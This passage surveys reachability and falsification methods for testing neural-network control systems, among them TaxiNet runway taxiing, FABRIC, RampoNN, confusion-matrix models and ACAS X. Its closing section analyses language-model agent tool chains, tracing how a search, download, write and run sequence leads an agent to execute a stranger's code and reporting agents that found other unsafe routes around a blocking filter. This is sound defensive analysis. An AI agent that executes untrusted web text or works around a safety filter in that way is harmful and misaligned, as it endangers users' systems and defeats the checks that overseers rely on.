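The analysis took about 6.5 hours, mostly to render images and run the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state, at 6 seconds per run, would have taken 67.5 days. They put the number of runs at about 10⁵, but this is probably a slip for 10⁶, because the grid has about 1.03 million states and 10⁵ runs would take only a week. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) estimates about 70 days for 10⁶ runs of the same system.

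Even with the right number, 67.5 days is a weak baseline. Exhaustive simulation is slow because runs from neighbouring starts pass through nearly the same states, and the simulator renders nearly the same pictures each time. A tester who has stored the network's output at every grid state could also use those outputs to simulate runs forwards without rendering anything new. Much of the reported saving therefore comes from storing the outputs rather than from calculating backwards.

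Random search is a more realistic alternative, and it did well. Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 random runs on average to hit the marking failure once, which takes about 15 minutes at 6 seconds a run. Roughly 0.7% of starts lead to the failure, so it is common compared with the one-in-a-million failures that make sampling impractical.

Sampling would therefore have found this failure, but a single failing run doesn't show the region it belongs to. The backward reachable set shows the positions and headings from which the marking causes this failure. It also lets a tester compare conditions across the whole runway. Chakraborty and Bansal compared the morning and night sets and discovered that the network performs better at night near the marking.

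### Gaps between grid points and the cost of more variables

The grid points are 22 centimetres apart sideways, 1.5 metres apart along the runway and about half a degree apart in heading. A network's output can change abruptly between neighbouring points. The software interpolates across such a jump, so it may miss an unsafe start or flag a safe one. The computed set is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, and a start outside it is not guaranteed to be safe.

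The result also depends on the scene the simulator rendered, because the calculation assumes that a given state always produces the same picture. A different time of day or a second aircraft on the runway would require a new set of pictures.

Adding variables leads to state explosion here too. Three variables with 101 values each give about a million points, four give 104 million and five give 10.5 billion. At the speed of the TaxiNet analysis, four variables would take 27 days and five would take more than seven years.

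Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed an indoor robot with five variables: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed and turning speed. They had to use a coarser grid, with only 21 values for some of the variables. The grid still had 24 million points, and the analysis took 6.5 days. It showed that the robot tries to drive through gaps too narrow for it. The robot also drove into one wall. After the researchers changed that wall's colour in the picture, the network chose a path along the floor.

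In the 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a second neural network, which learns the value function from sampled states. This method took about 15 hours to cover three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover, compared with about 19 hours for a grid. The saving is modest because most of the time still goes into rendering pictures and running TaxiNet. Chakraborty and colleagues expect a larger saving for systems with more variables. The learned value function is an approximation, so it doesn't provide the missing guarantee either.

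### Pushing an interval through two neurons

To cover the states between grid points, a tool has to bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works and why it is hard. Suppose a vehicle is at sideways position x, and the network calculates a correction u:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)  h₂ = max(0, x)  u = h₁ − h₂

The vehicle then moves to x′ = x − u. Both neurons are ReLUs, a common type. The vehicle can start anywhere from −1 to 1.

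The simplest method computes lower and upper bounds on the result of each operation. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The bounds on u are then 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The next position, x − u, therefore lies between −1 − 2 = −3 and 1 + 1 = 2.

The vehicle actually stays in a much smaller range. If x is zero or negative, u equals x + 1 and the vehicle moves to exactly −1. If x is positive, u equals 1 and the vehicle moves to x − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. Repeating both calculations gives these ranges:

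| Steps | Actual positions | Positions according to the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1 to 0 | −3 to 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −6 to 4 |
| 3 | −1 | −11 to 8 |

The vehicle settles at −1 while the computed range keeps growing. If the road ended 5 metres from the centre, the analysis would raise a false alarm after two steps. The bounds are loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x. Its lowest value for u combines h₁ = 0, which requires x = −1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = 1.

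Better tools bound each neuron by straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is exactly x + 1 and h₂ lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2, so u lies between (x + 1)/2 and x + 1. Subtracting u from x puts x′ between −1 and (x − 1)/2. Since (x − 1)/2 is at most 0, this gives the exact range of x′, from −1 to 0.

The line x is also a valid lower bound for h₂, but using it instead of 0 would only show that x′ is at least −2. Because the choice of lines affects the bound, tools adjust the lines automatically. In a larger network, no choice of lines fits every neuron, and the remaining errors build up over layers and time steps.

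Splitting the region also tightens the bounds. If the tool analyses the starts below and above zero separately, each neuron follows a single straight line in each half, so the line bounds become exact. But halving the range of every input gives 2ⁿ pieces for n inputs. A tool can instead encode the network exactly by adding a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that could fall on either side of zero. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with both continuous and whole-number variables, then searches the combinations. Only h₂ needs such a variable in the example, but a large network may need many thousands.

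### States that may reach the target and states that must

Working backwards through a network is harder still, because many inputs can lead to the same result. In the two-neuron example, every starting state from −1 to 0 leads to −1. Disturbances such as wind add to the difficulty, because a single starting state can then lead to several states.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore compute two backward sets. The *may* set contains every state that at least one permitted disturbance takes to the target, and the *must* set contains every state that all permitted disturbances take there. For example, if a car moves forward between 0.75 and 1.25 metres per step and the target is the stretch from 3 to 4 metres, the one-step *may* set runs from 1.75 to 3.25 metres and the *must* set from 2.25 to 2.75 metres.

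Proofs of safety use the may set of the unsafe states. A tool can over-approximate this set, since every start outside the larger set is still safe. To prove that the system reaches a goal, a tool has to under-approximate the must set of the goal, so that the system reaches the goal from every start included.

The distinction between may and must sets is also useful for testing, though FABRIC computes must sets only for goals. If a starting state is in the must set of the unsafe states, the system fails under any disturbance, so a tester only has to set the starting state. If the starting state is only in the may set, the tester also has to find a disturbance that causes the failure.

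No scalable algorithm computes must sets directly, according to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short early version of the work. FABRIC approximates both sets with boxes. For the may set, it encodes the network and the system's motion as a mixed-integer program and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which one step can lead to the target. It repeats the calculation inside the resulting box, where the bounds on the system's motion are tighter, until the box no longer shrinks noticeably.

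For the must set, FABRIC's most successful variant samples points inside the may box and keeps those that always lead to the target. It fits a large box among these points and checks the whole box with forward analysis. If the check fails, it repeats the process inside that box.

FABRIC combines these sets with forward analysis so that neither direction has to cover the whole run. In a benchmark with a simple car, it computes 47 steps forwards from the start and 3 steps backwards from the unsafe states. If the forward sets contain no unsafe state and the last one does not overlap the backward sets, the car is safe.

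With the largest network for that car, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids the unsafe area, a total about 3.7 times faster. FABRIC was slower on the other two benchmarks. It took about eight times as long for an easy cart problem and about twice as long for an aircraft with six state variables.

### Adding a model of the camera

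The networks in the FABRIC benchmarks read the system's state directly. To analyse a network that reads pictures, a tool also needs a formal model of the camera. Katz and colleagues built one for TaxiNet by training a neural network to draw the runway as the camera would see it. The inputs to this image generator are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the picture, for example by changing how visible the centreline's dashes are. They joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs instead of one for every pixel.

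*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had to simplify the pictures. It reduced them from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and replaced the first generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it.

Katz and colleagues then divided the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, they used a tool to bound the steering angles that the joined network could produce, and from these bounds they worked out which cells the aircraft might enter next. A cell is certainly safe if no path from it through successive cells leads off the runway. If a path does lead off the runway, the result is inconclusive, because the path may be spurious.

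They proved that, for every picture the generator can draw, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centreline within a few seconds. Yet Chakraborty and Bansal found that a runway marking makes the same controller steer the aircraft off the runway. The training pictures probably explain the difference. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway, whereas the marking caused failures from about 110 metres. If both groups measured from the same point, the generator never learned to draw the marking. The proof would then hold for the generator's pictures but would not cover the failure.

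In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the extra inputs to the image model are physical quantities such as lighting, so a tester can state the range of conditions a proof covers. The guarantee still holds for the real system only to the extent that the image model accurately reproduces the camera's images.

Their procedure first simulates sampled starts and conditions in each cell, then applies forward and backward analysis only to cells where sampling finds no failure. On an emergency-braking benchmark with grey pictures and an earlier image generator, the procedure decided every cell, whereas the best earlier tool had left 38% of the state space undecided. With colour pictures and the new image model, it decided more than 80%. Uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs, so on this benchmark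 the formal analysis was mainly useful for proving the remaining cells safe.

### Using reachable sets to direct falsification

Even when bounds are too loose for a complete proof, they can rule out parts of the search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses them this way to find faults in control software. Its neural networks have a different role from the one in TaxiNet. They model the physical machine and the requirement, while the controller is an ordinary program.

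One of their programs controls a car engine and chooses among four formulas for the throttle, depending on speed and engine revolutions. Over ten steps, the program could take 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of branches. RampoNN works through them as follows:

1. A solver finds the range of commands that each branch can produce.
2. One network predicts the range of states that the engine could reach under those commands.
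3. Another network converts these states into a range for the robustness value.
4. If the whole range is positive, RampoNN discards every sequence that begins with these branches. If the range contains zero, it extends the sequence by another branch.
5. A conventional falsification tool searches the sequences that remain.

Discarding works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU neurons with neurons based on Bernstein polynomials, whose values always lie between their smallest and largest coefficients. They compared the volume of each computed set with the volume that random samples filled:

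| Model | Hidden layers | Computed volume with ReLU | Computed volume with Bernstein polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 3 of 128 neurons | 4.2 times the sampled volume | 1.9 times |
| Water tank | 4 of 1,024 neurons | 220 times | 2.5 times |
| Engine | 3 of 256 neurons | 3.9 times | 2.4 times |
| Engine | 5 of 2,048 neurons | 18,701 times | 20 times |

Tsujio and colleagues write that the last Bernstein set is only about 19% too large, but according to the volumes they list, it is 20 times the sampled volume. The ReLU networks in these comparisons also made larger errors on test data, so part of the excess volume of their sets may come from poor predictions rather than loose bounds.

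With ReLU bounds, the method classified almost every sequence as uncertain and ran out of time after three hours. With Bernstein polynomials, it reduced the search time by up to 98.27% and was the only method to find certain faults in the engine program that take ten steps to appear. A falsification tool without guidance also ran out of time. But that tool had to search each branch sequence separately, which random testing of the whole system would not have to do, so the comparison doesn't show that sampling would have missed the faults.

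The method could also discard an unsafe sequence if the real engine differs from the engine network by more than the user assumed. RampoNN enlarges its sets to allow for the network's prediction errors, but the user has to supply the limit on those errors.

### Searching a learned copy of the system

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace the whole simulated system with a learned copy, called a surrogate. They simulate many random runs and train a neural network to predict the system's state at a given time from its initial state and inputs. They then use existing tools for attacking or verifying neural networks to search for an input that the surrogate maps to an unsafe state, and run that input on the real simulator. If the simulated system doesn't fail, they exclude that input and search again.

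This network version found failures in 14 of the 37 test problems. It could not express the requirements of 13 others, so it succeeded on 14 of the 24 problems it could attempt. Training a network took up to 4.3 hours.

The other surrogate, a decision tree, did better. It groups runs by a series of simple conditions on their inputs and predicts a robustness value for each group. The program then simulates random runs that meet the conditions for the group with the worst predicted value, and retrains the tree if none of them fails. This method found failures in 33 of the 37 problems, including 23 of the 24 that the network version could attempt.

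In one navigation problem, the failure occurs in about 0.003% of random runs. The decision tree version found the failure in all ten attempts, taking about two and a half minutes on average, while the network version found it in five of ten. But about 90% of the decision tree version's time went into simulating random runs for training, so the method needs a large random sample before it can direct the search.

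Unlike either version, FReaK, a tool that Kundu and colleagues compare with theirs, computes reachable sets. Its surrogate is linear in a transformed set of variables, which makes the reachable set easy to compute. FReaK picks the run in that set with the lowest robustness value and tries it on the simulator. If the run is spurious, FReaK retrains the surrogate with new data. It needed few simulations on most problems in the field's annual competition.

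### How large a network the methods can handle

The published experiments encode or bound networks of these sizes:

| Study | Role of the network | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | image generator joined to the aircraft's controller | layers of up to 256 neurons, pictures of 8 by 16 pixels |
| Akinwande and colleagues (FABRIC) | controller that reads the state directly | 96 to 1,000 hidden neurons, with 4 to 6 state variables |
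| Kundu and colleagues | copy of the whole simulated system | 5 to 7 hidden layers of up to 512 neurons |
| Tsujio and colleagues | model of the physical machine | up to 16.9 million parameters with Bernstein polynomials |

The last row needs some caution because the set computed for its network of 16.9 million parameters was 20 times too large. The method also requires a special kind of neuron, so a tester can't apply it to an ordinary network that somebody else has already trained.

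Sampling on a grid has no such limit, because it only runs the network. The indoor robot's controller was a modified ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, far larger than the controllers in the FABRIC benchmarks. But a grid is feasible only when a few numbers describe everything that affects the picture. The VIVAS highway scenario has three cars, so describing each by only its position along the road, lane position and speed takes nine variables. A grid with ten values per variable would require a billion pictures.

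## Using measured error rates and derived requirements in place of the component

Storing a network's output at every grid state becomes impractical once a system has more than a few variables. A simpler abstraction groups the states into broad classes and records only how often the network mistakes one class for another. A tester can also leave the network out and derive which outputs the rest of the system can tolerate. Neither approach needs the network's weights, so both work for networks of any size.

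### From error counts to a probability of failure

A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used such tables to replace both the camera and TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and sorted the true and estimated values into five intervals of sideways position and three of heading. The counts for heading were:

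| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

"Straight" means within about 12 degrees of the centreline's direction. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the abstraction. For example, the network classified 2,139 of 7,035 straight headings as left, so the abstraction makes this mistake with probability 0.304.

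A simple controller uses the estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead, and fixed rules then determine the aircraft's next position and heading. These rules and the error rates form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the chance that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. One calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

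A tester can also extract the most likely path to a failure. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a program can give each step the length −ln p and find the shortest path. With the published numbers, the most likely path to an excessive heading has two steps. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. The network classifies the position correctly but the heading as left, with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, so the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of the centre and pointing right, but the network classifies it as in the centre and pointing left, with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036. The controller steers right again, and the aircraft turns too far. The path has a probability of about 0.009.

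To simplify the model, Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that errors in position and heading are independent, which let them multiply the rates for the two. Glare that spoils both estimates from the same picture would break this assumption.

The zero in the table is a bigger problem for anyone looking for rare failures. The network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, its true rate could still be about 0.14%. Any failure that depends on this mistake is unreachable in the model, whereas an arbitrary component would leave it reachable.

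The study also tested a guard, a set of rules that uses the network's internal values to flag images the network is likely to misread. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another picture. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. Among the accepted images, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated failure probabilities fell.

### Separate matrices for bright and dark images

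These error rates are averages over images taken in different light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and makes a matrix for each group. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the network read 964 bright images correctly and misread 44 as pointing left. With dark images, it made this mistake more often (621 images) than it gave the right answer (499). Across all positions, the network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

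Watson and colleagues then calculated failure probabilities for 40 steps, in two periods of 20 with constant lighting. For comparison, they also used a pooled matrix, which amounts to drawing the lighting afresh at every step:

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Failure probability, start in the centre and straight | Failure probability, start on the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
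| bright | dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| dark | bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| dark | dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| pooled | pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting as described, and the calculation assumes the worst for the remaining 10%.

For a start in the centre, the pooled failure probability of 0.307 is ten times the figure for a bright run and little more than half the figure for a dark one. If half of all runs were bright throughout and half were dark, the overall failure probability would be 0.29, close to the pooled figure. But a tester with only the pooled figure would not know to test in the dark. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high probabilities at face value, because they come from very simplified models.

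The same method can find the starting states that keep the failure probability within a given limit. For each lighting condition, a program computes the probability of failing within 20 steps from every starting state, and the probability of ending in each of the other states. The results for each condition form a matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives the probabilities for any sequence of bright and dark periods.

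When the sequence is unknown, Watson and colleagues bound the failure probability instead. Suppose that every period fails with probability at most ε from a certain set of starting conditions, and that the runs that do not fail meet those conditions again. Then k periods fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. They proved this for TaxiNet with ε = 0.306, but the resulting bound is 84% after only five periods, which is too loose to be much use.

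In their other case study, a model race car uses a laser scanner to steer through straights and turns. The probability of failure was 0.338 for four left turns in a row, 0.069 for four right turns, and 0.00 for four straights. By these figures, the car is much safer going clockwise around a track than anticlockwise.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An error rate measured on a small sample can be far from the true rate. If a network misreads 10 of 100 images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard and cautious choice, runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If a crash requires three independent errors, its probability could be anywhere from 0.00012 to 0.0055. Cubing the error rate widens the range from less than a factor of four to more than a factor of 40.

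Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final failure probabilities, but their tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the intervals into the model. In its *interval Markov decision process*, each estimated probability has a lower and an upper bound. Each state covers a small tile of real positions, so one command can lead to several next states. The model checker assumes the worst case within these limits. In the example with three errors, it would use an error rate of 17.6%.

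The result is a guarantee with two levels:

Pr( Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α

The outer probability, 1 − α, is the confidence that the intervals computed from the data contain the true error rates. If they do, at least a share 1 − β of runs is safe. Higher confidence requires wider intervals, which lowers the share of runs that the tool can guarantee to be safe.

The printed algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in one state, but not among the states. With hundreds of states, some intervals may miss the true rate, so the overall confidence appears to need a further correction. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) makes such a correction by dividing the permitted error by the number of states. Its intervals also have to cover every detection rate within a state, because a state spans a range of distances and a network may detect an obstacle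 more reliably at one end of that range than at the other.

Peper and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint, measures the waypoint's position with random noise, and must avoid two walls behind it. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, but every simulated run under the original conditions succeeded. In a separate experiment on the same simulated system, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 99.98%.

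The second example is a car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, with a network that reads the car's position from noisy pictures. The model guaranteed a success rate of 99.91% when the car started near the goal, already at top speed. Little could go wrong from there, so this is weak evidence about harder starting points.

### Errors that persist and conditions that change

Suppose that three errors in a row cause a crash, and that the network misreads 10% of all images. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1³ = 0.001. If an error lasts for the whole run, for example because of a dirty lens, the first error guarantees the other two, and the probability is 0.1. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, because it counts images one at a time and doesn't record whether errors occur in a row.

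Putting an interval around the error rate doesn't solve this problem. With 10 errors in 100 images, the upper limit of 17.6% gives a crash probability of at most 0.0055, still far below 0.1. The interval allows for a poor estimate of the average error rate, but the model draws each error independently. Peper and colleagues define their system this way, drawing a new random environment at every step.

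Using a separate matrix for each condition captures part of the dependence between errors. Suppose that 20% of runs take place in the dark, and that the network misreads half of the dark images and none of the bright ones. Its average error rate is still 10%, but separate matrices give three errors in a row a probability of 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025, which is 25 times the estimate from the pooled matrix. If the errors also persist within each dark run, the true figure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Watson and colleagues keep the lighting constant for 20 steps, but assume that only the lighting and the aircraft's current state affect the estimates. Their model therefore covers errors that persist because it is dark, but not those that persist because of a puddle or a scratched lens.

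Adding the previous result to the state would capture more of the dependence. The tester would count errors separately after correct and incorrect readings. If 90% of errors are followed by another error, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Counting errors this way requires recorded sequences instead of separate images, and neither of these two studies does it.

The same assumption affects the TaxiNet guard. The model allows ten attempts to get an acceptable picture, each of which fails with probability 0.179. If these attempts are independent, all ten fail about three times in 100 million. In practice, whatever made the first picture unacceptable may well affect the next nine.

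An error rate can also change when the system moves to a new environment. Watson and colleagues can cover a change between conditions for which they have images, but they leave gradual changes to future work. Peper and colleagues collect new data and estimate the probability that the old intervals still hold. For each state, they start by treating all possible sets of error rates as equally likely, then update this distribution with the new counts. They draw many sets of rates from the updated distribution and record the share that falls within the old intervals. Their overall confidence in the old model is the median of these shares over all states.

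In the waypoint experiment, this confidence was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from the original environment. When the researchers shifted the measured waypoint by 2.45 units or more, the confidence fell to zero and at most about half of the runs succeeded. They left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments were still within the model, so the results show a clear separation only for large shifts. The median is also a poor guide to rare failures, because the old error rates could be badly wrong in almost half of the states without changing the median much.

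### Deriving what the component must get right

The calculations so far derive the consequences of the network's errors. In their other 2023 study, Păsăreanu and colleagues applied *assumption generation* to TaxiNet. This method starts from the rest of the system and determines which errors would matter.

They replace the network with an arbitrary component and find every sequence of estimates that leads to a failure. The program also marks as a failure any point in a sequence where the network can no longer prevent one. Removing the marked points leaves a small state machine that accepts all the sequences that keep the aircraft safe, and only those. This is the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding requirement on the network that still guarantees the modelled system is safe, regardless of how the network's errors depend on each other.

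For example, take a model with three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, it has to steer left at once. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller do so:

- on the right, pointing right, which is correct
- in the centre, pointing right
- on the right, pointing straight ahead

The last two estimates are wrong but harmless in this situation. Each of the other six makes the aircraft leave the taxiway or turn too far. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead, only steering right is dangerous, and six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

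The study's published error rates can be used to check the network against this requirement. If errors in position and heading are independent, the network gives the correct estimate for an aircraft on the right and pointing right only 31% of the time, but it gives one of the three acceptable estimates 74% of the time. The share of images a tester has to worry about therefore falls from 69% to 26%.

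The calculated failure probability also depends strongly on how coarse the model is. An aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, has about an 8% probability of failing within two steps in the model with three positions, but only about 1% in the model with five, even though the network and the images are the same. The probability is higher with three positions because a single wrong turn takes the aircraft to the edge.

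The requirements stay small even when the model is large. With three positions, the state machine that reads only the network's estimates has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 positions, the state machine has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Generating the 301-state machine took 82 seconds.

This state machine can also run on the aircraft as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate the requirement. The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position, because in the model the starting point and the commands determine its path. A real aircraft can drift, so its position might differ from the one in the model.

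PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never fails with the monitor in place. But the probability that the network violates the requirement approaches 1 as the run gets longer, even for the more accurate of two networks, so the aircraft would eventually stop. How soon it stops depends on the network's accuracy. This calculation uses the confusion matrix, so it again treats successive errors as independent.

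### From unsafe states to new tests

None of these four studies ran the full system on new test inputs chosen using its analysis. Watson and colleagues suggest only that a designer should work on left turns. Peper and colleagues leave it to future work to concentrate their checks on the states that most affect the result. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose testing and training networks against the derived requirements, also as future work.

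A tester therefore has to infer a test from these results, but the inference is fairly short because every non-zero entry in a confusion matrix comes from stored images. For the two-step path to an excessive heading, a tester could look up the images behind each mistake, see what they have in common, and recreate those conditions in a simulator. The simulated run would show whether both mistakes can happen in succession.

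An earlier project did take this step. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft, tells pilots to climb, descend, or avoid doing either. It chooses this advice using a huge table of scores, which a program computed by optimising a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The table poses a similar problem to a neural network because it has no short description that an analyst could verify directly.

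In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked out separately when each piece of advice is safe. Aircraft must not come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For the advice "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the lowest path the pilot may fly curves upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then continues in a straight line. The advice is safe if the other aircraft always stays far enough below or to the side of this path.

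For example, two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, closing at 200 feet per second. One receives advice to climb, and its pilot reacts immediately. After t seconds, once it has reached the full climb rate, it is at least 25t − 39 feet above the other. If the aircraft start 4,500 feet apart, they come within 500 feet horizontally after 20 seconds, when the vertical gap is at least 461 feet, so the advice is safe. If they start 1,500 feet apart, they come that close after only 5 seconds, when the vertical gap may be only 86 feet, so the same advice is outside the safe region.

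The researchers used a theorem prover to show that advice from within these regions always prevents a near collision in their model. The most direct formula for a region refers to every future moment, which *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes makes it slow to check. The researchers therefore proved it equivalent to a longer formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that generates such formulas automatically.

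Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if its advice was outside the safe region but different advice would have been inside. For a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% include points where no available advice met the conditions, so not all of them were safe.

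In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They would pass each other safely if neither changed course, but the table's advice is "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off. About 20 seconds later, the two are 67 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

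A longer article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports that the researchers turned many counterexamples into test encounters and ran them on the full system. ACAS X resolved many of them by changing its advice later in the encounter. These counterexamples were spurious because the safe regions assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. The researchers then wrote a weaker condition that accepts advice if later advice can still prevent a near collision. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how the pilot reacts. They made further test encounters from these and gave them to the designers.

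The comparison covered only the grid points, although the real system interpolates between them. It assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later derived safe regions for an aircraft that may manoeuvre.

Jeannin and colleagues do not report how many test encounters there were or how many ended in a near collision, so the proportion cannot be compared with that for random encounters. The 2016 article also describes a case much like the one above, in which "do not climb" leads to a near collision. The ACAS X team had independently found that behaviour through simulation.

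## Finding reachable tool chains in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are ordinary programs for tasks such as searching the web, sending email or editing a database. The model reads the user's request and picks a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next choice. Most of this loop is ordinary software, so an analyst can describe it without simplifying flight equations or camera images.

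### Four tools that can run a stranger's code

An abstraction of an agent can include its tools, with their inputs, outputs and side effects, and its permissions, such as which tools need the user's approval. It can also include the data that passes between tools and any workflow steps that the developer has fixed in advance. It cannot include how the language model chooses the next step, because that choice depends on all the text the model has read. Instead, the abstraction can replace the model with a component that can call any permitted tool at any step.

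*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four tools. A user asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but the agent ends up executing text that a stranger wrote.

Suppose that search returns only web addresses, download accepts only those addresses, and run accepts only the name of a saved file. Four yes-or-no facts are then enough to describe the state:

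| Tool | What it needs | Fact that becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| search | nothing | the agent has a web address |
| download | a web address | the agent has text from the web |
| write file | text from the web | a file contains web text |
| run | a file that contains web text | the computer has executed web text |

Four facts, each true or false, allow 16 combinations. A search of the abstraction starts with all four false and ends a run once web text has been executed. It reaches only five of the combinations, and web text has been executed in one of them, so that failure is reachable. The witness trace, and therefore the tool sequence to test, is search, download, write file, run.

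Small changes to the tools can alter which chains are reachable. If search also returns excerpts from the pages it finds, the agent can skip the download and save an excerpt instead. If run also accepts a command as text, the agent can skip saving a file too, so search followed by run is enough.

Permissions can remove transitions from the abstraction. If the software requires the user's approval before every call to `run`, the agent cannot execute web text without that approval, whichever language model it uses. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never run downloaded files", removes no transitions, because the abstraction assumes that the model may make any call regardless of its prompt.

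Blocking one route may leave others open. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single experiment, but it shows why an exhaustive search is useful. After each new restriction, an analyst can repeat the search to see which routes remain, provided the abstraction includes all the tools involved.

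### Where program analysis loses the data

The four-tool abstraction assumed that downloaded text can pass through the language model and become the contents of a file. Tools that analyse real program code have trouble with this step. They follow data from a *source*, where untrusted data enters, to a *sink*, a dangerous operation such as running a command. At each function call they must determine which inputs influence the output. They normally do this from the function's code, but a call to a language model has no such code to analyse.

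Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, report that two mature analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, never treat a language model's output as untrusted, so they miss every flow that passes through the model. An analyst could instead treat the model as an arbitrary component and assume that every input influences its output, but this produces many false alarms.

Xu and colleagues look for a middle course by labelling how each input shows up in the output. Programs usually build a prompt from a template with slots for values such as a user's question or a document. The labels distinguish five levels of how much of a value survives:

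| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | the phrase "GDP of France" appears in the answer |
| The meaning, in other words | "fix the login bug" becomes a sentence about an authentication issue |
| The main points | a 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary |
| A single signal | a product review becomes the score 4 |
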